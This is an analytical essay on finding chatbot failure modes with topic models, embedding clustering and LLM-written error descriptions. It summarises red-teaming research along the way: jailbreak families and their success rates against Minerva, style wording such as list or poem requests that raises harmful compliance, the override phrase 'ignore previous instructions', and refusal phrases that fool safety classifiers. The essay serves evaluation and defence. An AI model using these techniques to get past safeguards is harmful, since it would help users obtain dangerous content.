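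1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. An analyst who reads ten transcripts from the casual topic will probably find seven or eight overruns, and may well name the topic "ignores length limits". The name would be wrong for a quarter of the topic's transcripts, and a quarter of the overruns would be in the other topic.

A larger K may separate both differences. With four topics, each combination of style and failure can have its own topic, and the gain rises to 45 ln 2, or 31.2 nats, before subtracting the penalty for choosing a topic. Ordinary LDA can also mix topics, so it might learn a small topic for each failure. The example therefore shows only which difference LDA tends to pick up first. But in a real log, subjects, languages and copied templates may also account for far more than five words per transcript, and extra topics will often capture those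 instead. Failures that fill the whole reply, such as long refusals, are much more likely to get their own topics.

Film reviews have the same problem. In *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, Dasgupta and Ng (2014) point out that a reviewer may write almost entirely about the plot and give an opinion only at the end. A program that groups reviews by their words will probably group them by plot, even if the user wants to separate praise from criticism. Dasgupta and Ng instead group the reviews in several ways, show the user typical words for each grouping, and let the user choose. This could also help with a chat log if one of the groupings follows the failures.

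Another remedy is to include the outcome in the model. Blei and McAuliffe (2010), in *Supervised Topic Models*, do this with supervised LDA, which generates a document's words as usual and then generates a label, such as a film's rating. For a numerical rating y, the model is

y ~ N(η₁z̄₁ + … + η_K z̄_K, δ)

Here z̄ₖ is the fraction of the document's tokens in topic k, ηₖ is the weight of that topic, and δ is the variance. The model now has to fit the ratings as well as the words. Supervised LDA predicted film ratings and the political tone of US Senate amendments better than a regression on ordinary LDA topics did.

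An analyst could use outcome labels from a chat log in the same way, but each transcript has only one label and many words. In the example above, a label that perfectly identifies which of the two failures occurred adds at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats, which raises the gain from splitting by failure to at most 4.2 nats, still far less than 27.7. The analyst would probably need to use more topics or remove some of the style words before fitting.

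### When a style exposes a weakness

The best argument for LDA is that some styles cause failures, so a topic about style can lead a developer to a real weakness. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven test collections and removed the wording that only set the style of the answer. For example, "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". One Mistral model refused the short version but complied with the full one. Of the 36 models tested, 32 complied more often when the style wording was present.

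This comparison is imperfect because a bare phrase such as "chemical warfare agents" is hardly a request, so the model has less to comply with. But the effect also appeared in a separate experiment with artificial styles, and a training experiment provides stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions that asked for lists, and it became more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. Training it on requests for poems had the same effect for poems. Adding a few safety examples in the matching style to the training data largely prevented this.

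A topic led by "create", "list" and "steps" could therefore help a developer, even though the failure, complying with a harmful request, is the same in every format. The developer could test list requests separately and add safety training in that format.

LDA can assign several topics to one conversation, so it also suits attacks that combine several methods. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack Minerva, a language model trained on Italian and English, and labelled the methods in each of the 1,364 conversations by hand. Most conversations used more than one method. The most effective pair, which worked in 6 of 20 conversations, required the model to continue a given opening and mixed harmful goals with legitimate ones.

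If LDA gave each technique its own topic, the analyst could check whether the chatbot fails more often in conversations with high shares of both topics, though 20 conversations are too few to be sure.

### What the failures alone can't show

Even when a style topic is common among failures, it may be just as common among successes. The two are linked by a simple identity:

P(topic | failure) / P(topic) = P(failure | topic) / P(failure)

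A topic model fitted only to failures can estimate a topic's share of the failures, P(topic | failure), but not its share of all transcripts, P(topic).

Giarrusso and colleagues counted both successful and unsuccessful attacks, so their data show how misleading it can be to look only at the model's failures. The students made the model fail in 185 conversations, or 13.6%. The table gives four of the seven families of attack. A conversation can use several methods, so it can count toward more than one percentage.

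| Family of attack | Share of all conversations | Share of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | 51% | 57% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 46% | 40% | 11.9% |
| Examples or false premises that steer the model | 15% | 18% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and disguised text | 10% | 7% | 9.4% |

Attacks that used conflicting goals succeeded slightly less often than average, but they were so common that they ranked as the second largest family among the successes. An analyst who saw only the successes might therefore make them a priority. Attacks that used misleading examples and premises worked more often than those that used conflicting goals, though they appeared in fewer than half as many successes. Some of these small differences may be due to chance.

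A broad category can also hide a technique that works well. Giving the model an opening to continue belongs to the conflicting-goals family, but it succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that used it. An LDA topic that combined the whole family would not show this success rate, even if the analyst had every unsuccessful attack.

In an early trial for their health misinformation study, Hussain and colleagues found that phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" were largely ineffective. Nobody could learn this by fitting LDA to their 109 successful prompts, because the collection leaves out the failed attempts. Toyer and colleagues likewise list 16 attack strategies that sometimes worked in Tensor Trust, but not how many times each one failed.

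Fitting LDA only to failed transcripts also changes which topics it finds. If every failure contains an appeal to an imaginary emergency, the words of that appeal don't distinguish one failure from another, so LDA may spread them over all the topics. It will separate the failures by subject or format instead. Including successes adds some transcripts without the appeal, which makes the pattern easier to find.

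Another option is to compare failures with successes directly. One of the methods in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) has a language model compare questions that another model answered wrongly with questions it answered correctly and describe how the two sets differ. An analyst using LDA can fit the topics to both sets and compare each topic's average share in the two sets.

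### Prompts, replies or descriptions of the error?

Which text the model is fitted to matters at least as much as the number of topics, K. Topics fitted only to prompts can't describe failures, but they are useful for sorting requests into comparable groups.

Fitting LDA to only the replies removes much of the prompt's influence. Suppose that 30 of the 40 style tokens in the earlier example are in the prompt, and all 5 failure tokens are in the reply. The gain from splitting by style then falls from 27.7 to 6.9 nats, while the gain from splitting by failure stays at 3.5. The gap is much smaller, but splitting by style still gives the larger gain because a chatbot often repeats the wording and format of the request.

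Analysts can get more from replies by fitting one topic model to the prompts and another to the replies, then counting which prompt topics go with which reply topics. If 95% of prompts in a recipe topic receive replies in a cooking topic and 5% receive refusals, the refusals are worth reading. This method can find a change of subject or an unexpected refusal, but it will miss a recipe with the wrong oven temperature.

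A third choice is to describe each error in words and group the descriptions. The descriptions for the cat poem and the hiking checklist from the first section might be "exceeded the four-line limit" and "exceeded the fifty-word limit", which share most of their words. If a description contains 15 tokens that depend on the failure and only 3 that depend on the prompt's style, splitting by failure gains 10.4 nats and splitting by style gains 2.1. LDA tends to split by whatever accounts for the most words, which here is the failure the analyst wants to find.

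*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such descriptions. The model received the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It broke the task into steps, found the first major error and gave it a short label. Another stage grouped the labels without using LDA. The resulting 17 categories, based on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, include missing required content, misread instructions and unjustified refusals.

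These categories are much closer to failure modes than most LDA topics because the description already contains a judgement about what went wrong, though that judgement can be mistaken. Labelling only the first major error misses later independent errors, and LDA might form topics from the describer's favourite phrases.

The method also works best when a correct answer is available, which is rare in deployment logs. Huang and colleagues restrict ProbeLLM to questions with verifiable answers. They group failures using both the question and a description of the error, because grouping by the question alone mixes different errors on the same subject. They also show a language model some failures from the edge of each group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help the language model describe where the failure stops as well as what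 the failures have in common.

### Testing a topic against outcomes

To find out whether a topic marks a failure, an analyst needs evidence that did not go into making the topic. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Divide the users at random into two halves, and remove from the second half any templates that also occur in the first. Fit LDA to the first half and choose a few topics that seem to be linked with failure.
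2. Have people or automatic evaluators label the outcomes in the second half without seeing the topics.
3. Estimate the chosen topics' shares in the second half, and compare the failure rates of transcripts with high and low shares, matching them by subject, chatbot version and type of task.
4. Check whether the difference remains among transcripts that use the same template.
5. Rewrite some of the prompts in another style, send both versions to the chatbot, and see whether it still fails.

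The split matters because an analyst who looks at enough topics will find some that match the failures by chance. With 50 topics and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would pass even if none were related to failure. Partly for this reason, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, recommend finding categories in one set of texts and testing them in another. They also recommend checking that a category's name matches its texts closely enough that moving between them doesn't surprise readers.

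Labelling replies without seeing the topics keeps the analyst's expectations from affecting the labels, but the labels can still depend on the same words as the topics. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine safety classifiers by inserting common refusal phrases into harmful replies, and found that the phrases could change a classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless even though the harmful content remained. A topic whose top words are "sorry" and "cannot" might therefore seem to mark safe replies only because the topic and the classifier's labels both depend on those words.

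It helps to define the outcome by something other than tone, such as whether the poem has four lines or the cited court case exists. This is harder for harmful replies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that automatic evaluators disagreed mainly about replies that included partial disclaimers, gave indirect help or began with a safety warning. It recommends using several different evaluators, so that the result doesn't depend on how one of them classifies such replies.

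This comparison requires matching for the same reason that comparisons between months do. The chatbot may fail more often on medical questions than on cooking questions, whatever their style. If most of the prompts in a list topic are medical, lists will then look riskier than they are.

Similarly, the students attacking Minerva had nine tasks, and the one that involved breaking arbitrary rules skewed the overall results with its 48% success rate. A technique that students used mainly on that task would look more effective than it was, so techniques can only be compared fairly within each task.

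Comparing transcripts within a single template is a stricter test, because it holds most of the wording constant. If the model answered some of the crowdworkers' insult puzzles and refused others, the template alone can't explain the difference. A topic based mainly on the template's words will make up almost the same share of each of these prompts, so it can't predict which ones led to a failure.

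These comparisons need about 430 transcripts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and more if a few users wrote many of the transcripts. If a topic contains only 40 transcripts, it is better to read them all and go straight to rewriting prompts.

### Rewriting the prompts

If the chatbot still exceeds a three-bullet limit after the analyst removes the "world-class chef" template, the template isn't necessary for the failure. If the failure disappears, the template is probably part of the cause, and the analyst can add it to prompts that previously worked to see whether they start failing. Each prompt needs several runs with and without the template because the chatbot's replies vary.

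Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, ran a test of this kind with requests to fabricate data, hide methods or break other research rules. They first compared requests similar in explicitness, type of misconduct and user intent to find features associated with refusal. They then rewrote 116 requests, changing one feature at a time, and sent both versions to eight models. The last column of the table gives the differences they found before rewriting.

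| Change to the request | Requests | Refused before | Refused after | Difference in the earlier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the action is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% | 88% | +33 points |
| State the facts that the text would hide or misrepresent | 32 | 49% | 65% | +9 points |
| State the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% | +7 points |
| Give better writing, not deception, as the goal | 13 | 44% | 41% | −7 points |

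The earlier comparisons pointed in the right direction each time, which is encouraging for analysts who can only compare existing transcripts, but they underestimated the effect of revealing hidden facts. Changing the goal had no clear effect in the experiment, though with only 13 requests, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The largest effect comes partly from differences in content. A request to write a misleading methods section calls for a different reply than a question about whether writing one is acceptable, which a model can properly answer by saying no. Stating the hidden facts also gives the model more information. These experiments show that the way someone presents a request can matter a great deal, but they don't separate the effect of wording from that of content.

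Rewriting can also introduce selection bias. Meguimtsop and Acuna began with 200 requests, but their editing model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to rewrite 40. They dropped another 44 because the rewrites failed a check that the intended feature, and no other important one, had changed. The results may therefore not apply to the requests hardest to rewrite, which could include some of the worst.

Paraphrasing prompts is a cleaner way to test the effect of wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when the user claimed to be a lawyer or to work for a supreme court. The study then paraphrased these claims, keeping their length and style similar, to check whether the exact phrasing was responsible. Llama's refusals changed by only one in 200, but those of another model, Apertus, rose from 34 to 57 for the lawyer and from 29 to 55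 for the court. The study concludes that the claim of authority causes the extra refusals. This seems right, since refusals stayed well above the level without a claim, but for Apertus the size of the effect depended on the wording.

Some changes to a prompt have no detectable effect on refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. Of the 88 pairs, 56 had identical refusal rates, and in about half of the rest the self-serving version was refused more often. LDA could easily learn separate topics for charitable and selfish language in such a collection, but this evidence suggests those topics would be of little use for predicting refusals.

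One rewrite per prompt may not be enough. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4-series models, argues that a model can look robust when testers try only one wording, even though small changes to that wording would alter its decision. It also finds that stability depends on what the user asks the model to produce. An analyst should therefore try several paraphrases in the original style and several in the new one. If the failure rate varies as much within a style as between the two, the topic's style probably doesn't explain the failures.

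Even a successful rewrite may leave the cause unclear. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models whether fulfilling a request would involve misconduct, the models identified misconduct in 91% of the most disguised requests, but they refused only 33% when asked to carry them out. A model that fails to recognise misconduct could produce the same transcript as one that recognises it but helps anyway, so a topic model couldn't distinguish the two. Asking the model separately helps, but its answer doesn't prove that it recognised the problem while writing the original reply.

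All these experiments require access to the version of the chatbot that produced the log. For an old public collection, that version may no longer be available, and a newer one may fail differently. The analyst can then compare only existing transcripts.

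## Do embeddings and model-written summaries do better?

Two newer approaches also group transcripts for a person to read, but they don't depend on shared words. One clusters embeddings, as BERTopic does. The other has a language model describe each conversation or error, then clusters the descriptions. Either can group "I can't help with that" with "This isn't something I'm able to do", while LDA could easily assign them to different topics. For finding failures, though, the choice of which text to analyze still matters more than the method of comparing it.

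### Clustering embeddings

Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, applied BERTopic to conversations from LMSYS, the project behind LMSYS-Chat-1M. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each conversation into a list of numbers, 384 in this case.
2. A program called UMAP compresses each list to a few numbers while trying to keep similar conversations close together.
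3. A clustering program called HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as outliers.
4. BERTopic scores the words in each cluster and uses the highest-scoring ones to describe it.

HDBSCAN does not use the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two conversations. It uses

max{ d(a, b), coreₖ(a), coreₖ(b) }

where coreₖ is the distance from a conversation to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose two conversations share a rare failure and are only 0.2 apart, but each is 0.9 from its fifteenth nearest neighbour. With k at 15, HDBSCAN treats them as 0.9 apart and will probably label both as outliers. This stops stray conversations from joining unrelated clusters, but it can hide a failure that has happened only twice.

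BERTopic scores word w in a cluster by multiplying w's share of the cluster's words by log(1 + A / f), where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is how often w occurs across all clusters. Suppose every cluster has 10,000 words. If "dragon" occurs 50 times in one cluster and 60 times overall, its score there is about 0.026. If "write" occurs 100 times in that cluster but 5,000 times overall, its score is only about 0.011. The highest-scoring words therefore distinguish clusters well, but BERTopic picks them after the clustering, so they may not explain why the embeddings were close.

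In 2024, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* used BERTopic on all 38,961 transcripts in Anthropic's red-team collection. BERTopic found 38 topics and left 11,365 transcripts, or 29%, as outliers. The three largest topics were about racism, theft and sex. The fourth largest, with 2,463 transcripts, had leading phrases such as "human assistant" and "assistant sorry", which mix speaker labels with small talk. The researchers could not match this topic to any type of attack.

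Attacks succeeded about as often in the outliers (22.5%) as in the transcripts that had a topic (23.1%). An analyst who read only the topics would miss 2,557 successful attacks, 29% of the total.

The success rate was 28% across the topics about malicious uses and 18% across those about information hazards, such as requests for someone's address. But one of the four types of model received 79% of the information-hazard attacks and 54% of the malicious-use attacks, so the gap may be partly due to which models the testers attacked.

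BERTopic produced 29 topics from the LMSYS conversations, such as recipes, databases and logic puzzles, and about 24,000 outliers. Bhandarkar and colleagues compared the topics with users' votes between pairs of replies, which is more informative than looking at topics alone. However, a vote only shows which reply someone preferred, and both may be wrong. There is also some doubt about the data, because the researchers say the conversations date from April to August 2023, but two of the most common models, a version of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, came out that November.

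BERTopic is more convincing as a way to learn what people use a model for. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, studied ten months of GPT-4 use by security staff, first with BERTopic and then with their own workflow. In both analyses, the staff mainly wanted help understanding complex strings of text, which accounted for about 40% of use. Neither result shows how often GPT-4 explained a string correctly.

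### Clustering descriptions of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to analyse how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. A language model first extracts "facets" of each conversation, such as its subject, its language or the user's task (*Clio*, 2024). The system then embeds one of the written facets and groups the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of K clusters. A language model names the clusters, and the system arranges them in a hierarchy so that an analyst can move from a broad cluster, such as "writing assistance", to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy.

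*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, describes two further safeguards. Clio removes clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users, and another language model checks the remaining summaries for personal details.

The minimum number of users also solves a problem with LDA, which is that one person's repeated requests can form a topic. If one person asks for 300 limericks about their cat, those requests won't appear as a cluster. But the minimum could hide a serious failure that has happened to 30 people. A developer looking for failures would want a low minimum for conversations and a separate minimum for users, if its privacy rules allow that.

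Whether Clio can find failures depends largely on the choice of facet. If the facet is the task, a four-line poem about a cat and a nine-line one belong in the same cluster, even though only the nine-line poem broke the user's limit. The analyst could instead ask the language model which instruction, if any, the chatbot failed to follow. Clio might then group the nine-line poem with the overlong hiking checklist. This would work less well when the chatbot invents a book, because the language model has to know or check that the book doesn't exist.

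*Urania* (2025) follows Clio's design but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published results. It generated about 4,000 summaries, clustered them into about 70 groups, and used Gemini to name the groups. This limit makes rare failures harder to find, because it has to obscure results that depend on only a few people's conversations.

### Describing the error first

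ProbeLLM, from Huang and colleagues, groups failures by both the question and a description of the error. It uses GPT-5.2 to write the descriptions and HDBSCAN to cluster the failures. It also writes its own test questions and concentrates on areas where earlier questions exposed failures, so a cluster may be large only because ProbeLLM tested that area more.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), which tested AI agents on long biological analyses, goes further in removing the subject matter. Claude Opus 5 wrote an account of each failed attempt, then reduced it to one sentence without the names of genes, diseases or files. The same mistake in studies of two different diseases could then produce similar sentences.

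These sentences fell into 15 clusters, which held 54% of the failed attempts. Shaked and Nagisetty set three clusters aside because they did not show a failure by the agents. Two came from tool outages and held 221 and 158 attempts. The third held 137 attempts and mixed agents that ran out of time with attempts at a single task that used the wrong version of a genome. If no one had read the clusters, the tool outages could easily have been mistaken for agent failures.

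The other 12 clusters are much closer to failure modes than most LDA topics are. In one, the agent wrote its answer from memory without opening the data. That cluster contained half of the clustered attempts by Grok 4.3 and at most 7% of those by any other agent. Shaked and Nagisetty attribute most of the attempts outside the 12 clusters to one-off mistakes, but they set the minimum cluster size at 60, so those attempts could include a mistake that occurred 50 times.

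Researchers can also cluster descriptions of errors by counting words. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that two language models had to solve together, each with half the information. GPT-4o-mini described 700 failed conversations using a neutral prompt that listed no types of failure. The researchers converted the descriptions into weighted counts of words and word pairs, then grouped them into 16 clusters.

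The number of clusters was set at 16 because that was the smallest number at which each cluster was dominated by a single family of puzzles. This is a strange way to look for failure modes, because under this rule a cluster containing the same mistake from all three families would be a reason to keep splitting.

In a stronger next step, Sun and colleagues sorted the clusters into four stages at which a conversation can go wrong: making unsupported claims, not asking the partner for information, not combining the two halves, and accepting an answer without working through it again. A language model then labelled successful and failed conversations for each stage. Four experts labelled 100 conversations without seeing those labels or the scores. Agreement (kappa) between the model and the expert majority ranged from 0.51 to 0.73.

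Adding instructions about all four stages to the prompt closed about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the gap between the pairs and a single model with all the information. This is good evidence that the stages matter, though it doesn't validate the 16 clusters.

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They collected 1,244 failures and generated 536 descriptions. These usefully separate failures that a cruder scheme would group as "incomplete work", such as planning an action without taking it and finishing a calculation without saving the result.

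Two people each checked the descriptions assigned to 30 failures. One accepted 28 and the other 26, and each correctly rejected 25 of 30 similar descriptions from other groups. But the 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, about two per group, and only 27 groups contained failures from more than one combination. The descriptions seem accurate, but many may describe a single incident rather than a recurring failure.

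### Can these methods find failures that are already known?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* is the most useful test because it starts with patterns that the methods should find. In an earlier project, researchers clustered questions by their embeddings, described the clusters where a model often failed, and taught people these descriptions. The teaching didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help, and the paper examines why.

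It measures a pattern by its coverage and its error ratio. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. If a model gets 30 of 90 questions about fractions wrong and makes 200 errors in total, fractions have a coverage of 15% and an error ratio of 0.5.

The researchers used 4,900 maths problems labelled with 49 school standards, and the maths and health sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They treated a label as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

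The study then tested whether four methods could find the patterns without seeing the labels. A language model, o3-mini, scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Each known pattern received the score of its best match. o3-mini's scores agreed closely with a person's. The table shows the results when the methods saw the questions but not the model's reasoning.

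| Method | How it works | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o reads all the failures and describes what they share | 3.58 | 2.86–4.47 |
| Mapper Graphs | Software merges neighbouring clusters of embeddings that contain many errors, and GPT-4o describes them | 3.25 | 1.67–4.53 |
| D5 | GPT-4o describes how failures differ from successes | 2.98 | 2.40–3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Software clusters embeddings, and a language model describes each cluster and refines the description using similar questions outside it | 2.89 | 2.40–3.13 |

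Mapper Graphs has six results and the other methods have seven. The researchers found that descriptions scoring 4 were usually detailed enough to be useful, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. IntegrAI, the method from the earlier project, never scored far above 3, which may help explain why the teaching hadn't worked.

Asking a language model to read the failures did better than clustering their embeddings in most cases, which suggests that an analyst needs more than better embeddings. But a language model can't read hundreds of thousands of failed conversations from a deployment log at once. The analyst would have to give it a sample, which can miss rare failures.

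D5 scored lower than Direct in six of seven cases. This result is more surprising, because D5 compares failures with successes, which should show what distinguishes the failures. The study does not establish why D5 scored lower, but the comparison may draw attention to small differences between the two sets instead of to the broad subjects that the researchers had labelled.

The main weakness of the test is that the known patterns are subjects, such as a type of equation, rather than descriptions of what the model did wrong. In the maths section of MMLU, all five subjects counted as failure patterns, so a method could score well just by listing the subjects in the questions. Direct and Mapper Graphs both got their best scores in that section. The scoring also didn't penalise false patterns, so a method that produced five correct descriptions and twenty invented ones would still do well. LDA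 wasn't tested, and it might do better on a task like this than at finding failure modes.

In the same study, 20 people also learned failure descriptions from the earlier project. They judged whether to use the model for the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and 18 people improved. The study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

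People also applied the descriptions to cases they didn't cover. Their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Even a true description can be too vague for a reader to know which new cases it covers, and a developer could misapply it when deciding what to fix.

### Direct comparisons with LDA

*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) compared LDA, BERTopic and a method based on GPT-4o-mini on 12,747 posts about how the QAnon conspiracy movement affected personal relationships. The results may not carry over to chat logs. The study ran each method three times with 50 topics. The adjusted Rand index measures how consistently the runs grouped the posts. It is 1 when the groups are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

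| Method | Agreement between runs | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.873 | −0.030 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o-mini method | 0.533 | −0.136 | 0.092 |
| LDA | 0.135 | −0.064 | 0.317 |

Agreement between LDA runs was very poor, perhaps partly because this measure requires each post to belong to a single group. If LDA gives a post shares of 40% and 38% for two topics, a tiny change can move the whole post from one group to the other. Fifty topics may also have been too many for posts on such similar subjects. Still, the result is a reason for caution for an analyst who wants to assign each transcript to one group.

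Other evidence is more mixed. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues that found no clear winner between traditional topic models and language models. People preferred the language models' output, but it was less stable and sometimes made up. LDA was also competitive in the *ProxAnn* tests described earlier. None of these comparisons used failures in chat logs, so it is still unclear whether BERTopic would be better than LDA at finding them.

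### Which of LDA's assumptions remain?

| Problem | Clustering embeddings | Clustering model-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Mostly solved, though opposite sentences can still have similar embeddings | Mostly solved, if the describing model reads the turns carefully |
| Synonyms and several languages | Much improved with a suitable embedding model | Much improved, since all descriptions can be in one language |
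| Subject and style outweigh the failure | Remains | Much improved if the description covers only the error |
| Repeated users and templates | Remains | Remains, unless the system sets a minimum number of users |
| Change over time | Remains | Remains, and the describing model can change too |
| Number of groups | The analyst sets a minimum cluster size or K | The same |
| Several failures in one conversation | Usually one cluster per conversation | Solved only if each error has its own description |

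Copied prompts may be an even bigger problem for HDBSCAN than for LDA. Hundreds of prompts from the same template have nearly identical embeddings, so they form a dense region that HDBSCAN groups into a cluster. Analysts still need to deduplicate the text before clustering and count users separately from conversations.

HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters itself, but that number depends on settings the analyst chooses. Bhandarkar and colleagues raised the minimum cluster size and adjusted other settings until they had 29 topics that made sense to them. ProbeAgent has a setting for how much more similar the failures in a group must be to one another than to failures outside it. When Huang and colleagues removed this requirement in a test on 961 failures, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 failures. Because the number of groups depends so much on this setting,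 it can't be taken as the number of ways agents fail.

Selection also remains a problem whenever a system describes only failures, because there are no successful conversations to compare them with. Sun and colleagues made this comparison possible by labelling both.

### When the description is wrong

A language model can invent a reason for a failure when it summarizes a transcript. LDA can group transcripts badly, but it can't make this error. For example, if a file is missing at the end of a transcript, the model may give the plausible explanation that the agent forgot to save it, when the agent would have failed for another reason anyway.

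ProbeAgent includes a good way to test an explanation of a failure. It builds new tasks that keep the supposed cause but change the subject, the data or the file format, then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. For example, if an agent supposedly failed to save a spreadsheet after analysing it, the new task might be to query a database and save the result in another format.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way, and 94 of them had at least three new tasks. Among those 94, the mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks for 20 explanations, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48, or about half. Some of those 48 may still be right, because some mistakes depend on the details of one task and others happen only occasionally. But a language model's account of a single transcript isn't enough evidence to justify spending a month on a fix.

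The describing model's habits can also make failures look similar. In *The Collaboration Tax*, seven of the 16 cluster names have the same form, such as "moved_without_confirming_layout" and "assumed_pairs_without_validation". The puzzle-solvers may have kept skipping checks, or GPT-4o-mini may tend to explain failures that way. The researchers tried to prevent vague names by banning words such as "verify", but one of the final names is "failed_to_verify_triangle_existence". Having a second language model describe a sample of the failures without seeing the first descriptions would help show which patterns depend on the describer.

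Updates to the describing model can produce false trends. Suppose a developer starts using a newer model in April, and it mentions missing sources more often than the old one did. The cluster for missing sources will grow even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The developer can check by having the new model describe some of March's conversations again. Changing the embedding model causes a similar problem, because embeddings from two models are not directly comparable. The developer then has to re-embed the whole log.

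### Where LDA still has an advantage

LDA takes so little compute that it can be run on every transcript. In the ProbeAgent tests, comparing 961 failures took 7,449 calls to a language model, on top of those needed to describe the failures. Many of the comparison calls may have been unnecessary, since a version that used a single similarity threshold made none and did about as well. But the descriptions still cost money, and sending private conversations to an outside company's model may not be allowed.

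An analyst can also rerun LDA years later with the same software, data and random seed and expect the same topics. The same is true of BERTopic if the analyst also keeps a copy of the embedding model and fixes UMAP's random seed. Repeating an analysis is harder with a commercial language model, because its developer may change or withdraw it. Getting the same topics from the same seed is a narrower kind of repeatability than getting similar topics from different seeds, which LDA did badly at in the QAnon comparison.

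An analyst can also use LDA's probabilities to find the new conversations that old topics predict worst. HDBSCAN's outliers can serve a similar purpose, but k-means assigns even a strange conversation to the nearest cluster.

Finally, LDA allows a conversation to belong to several topics, which is useful because failures often occur together. Sun and colleagues found problems at two or more of their four stages in 67% of the failed conversations, and a method that assigns each conversation to one cluster misses some of these problems. ProbeAgent avoids this by recording each error in a run separately, which is probably better than LDA's topic shares when the model writing the descriptions is reliable.

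Given these strengths, an analyst could combine the methods by using LDA or BERTopic to choose a varied sample from the whole log, then having a language model describe the errors in that sample. The analyst could then fit LDA to the descriptions, cluster the descriptions' embeddings, and compare the topics with the clusters.

### Searching for prompts that cause failures

A developer who can still query the model doesn't have to start from old transcripts. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of ordinary requests that lead a model to break a stated principle. A category might be "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles".

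One language model proposes categories, and another writes many realistic requests for each. The model under test answers them, and a scoring model estimates how badly each reply breaks the principle. A category's score is based on all its replies, including the successes. The search then concentrates on categories similar to the worst ones. It also filters out requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, to avoid obvious results.

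The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal acts. With the same number of requests, their two search methods found categories where the models did worse than in those found by random sampling. In one case, questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. An LDA topic might have picked up the language or the list format, but it would not have shown that the combination was risky.

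The categories still describe requests, not failures. The principle defines the failure in advance, so this method won't discover a type of failure that no principle covers. It also depends on the scoring model, which may mistake a quotation for an endorsement. But Rahn and colleagues measure what the model does in each category from the start, whereas an analyst with a set of topics or clusters still has to find that out.
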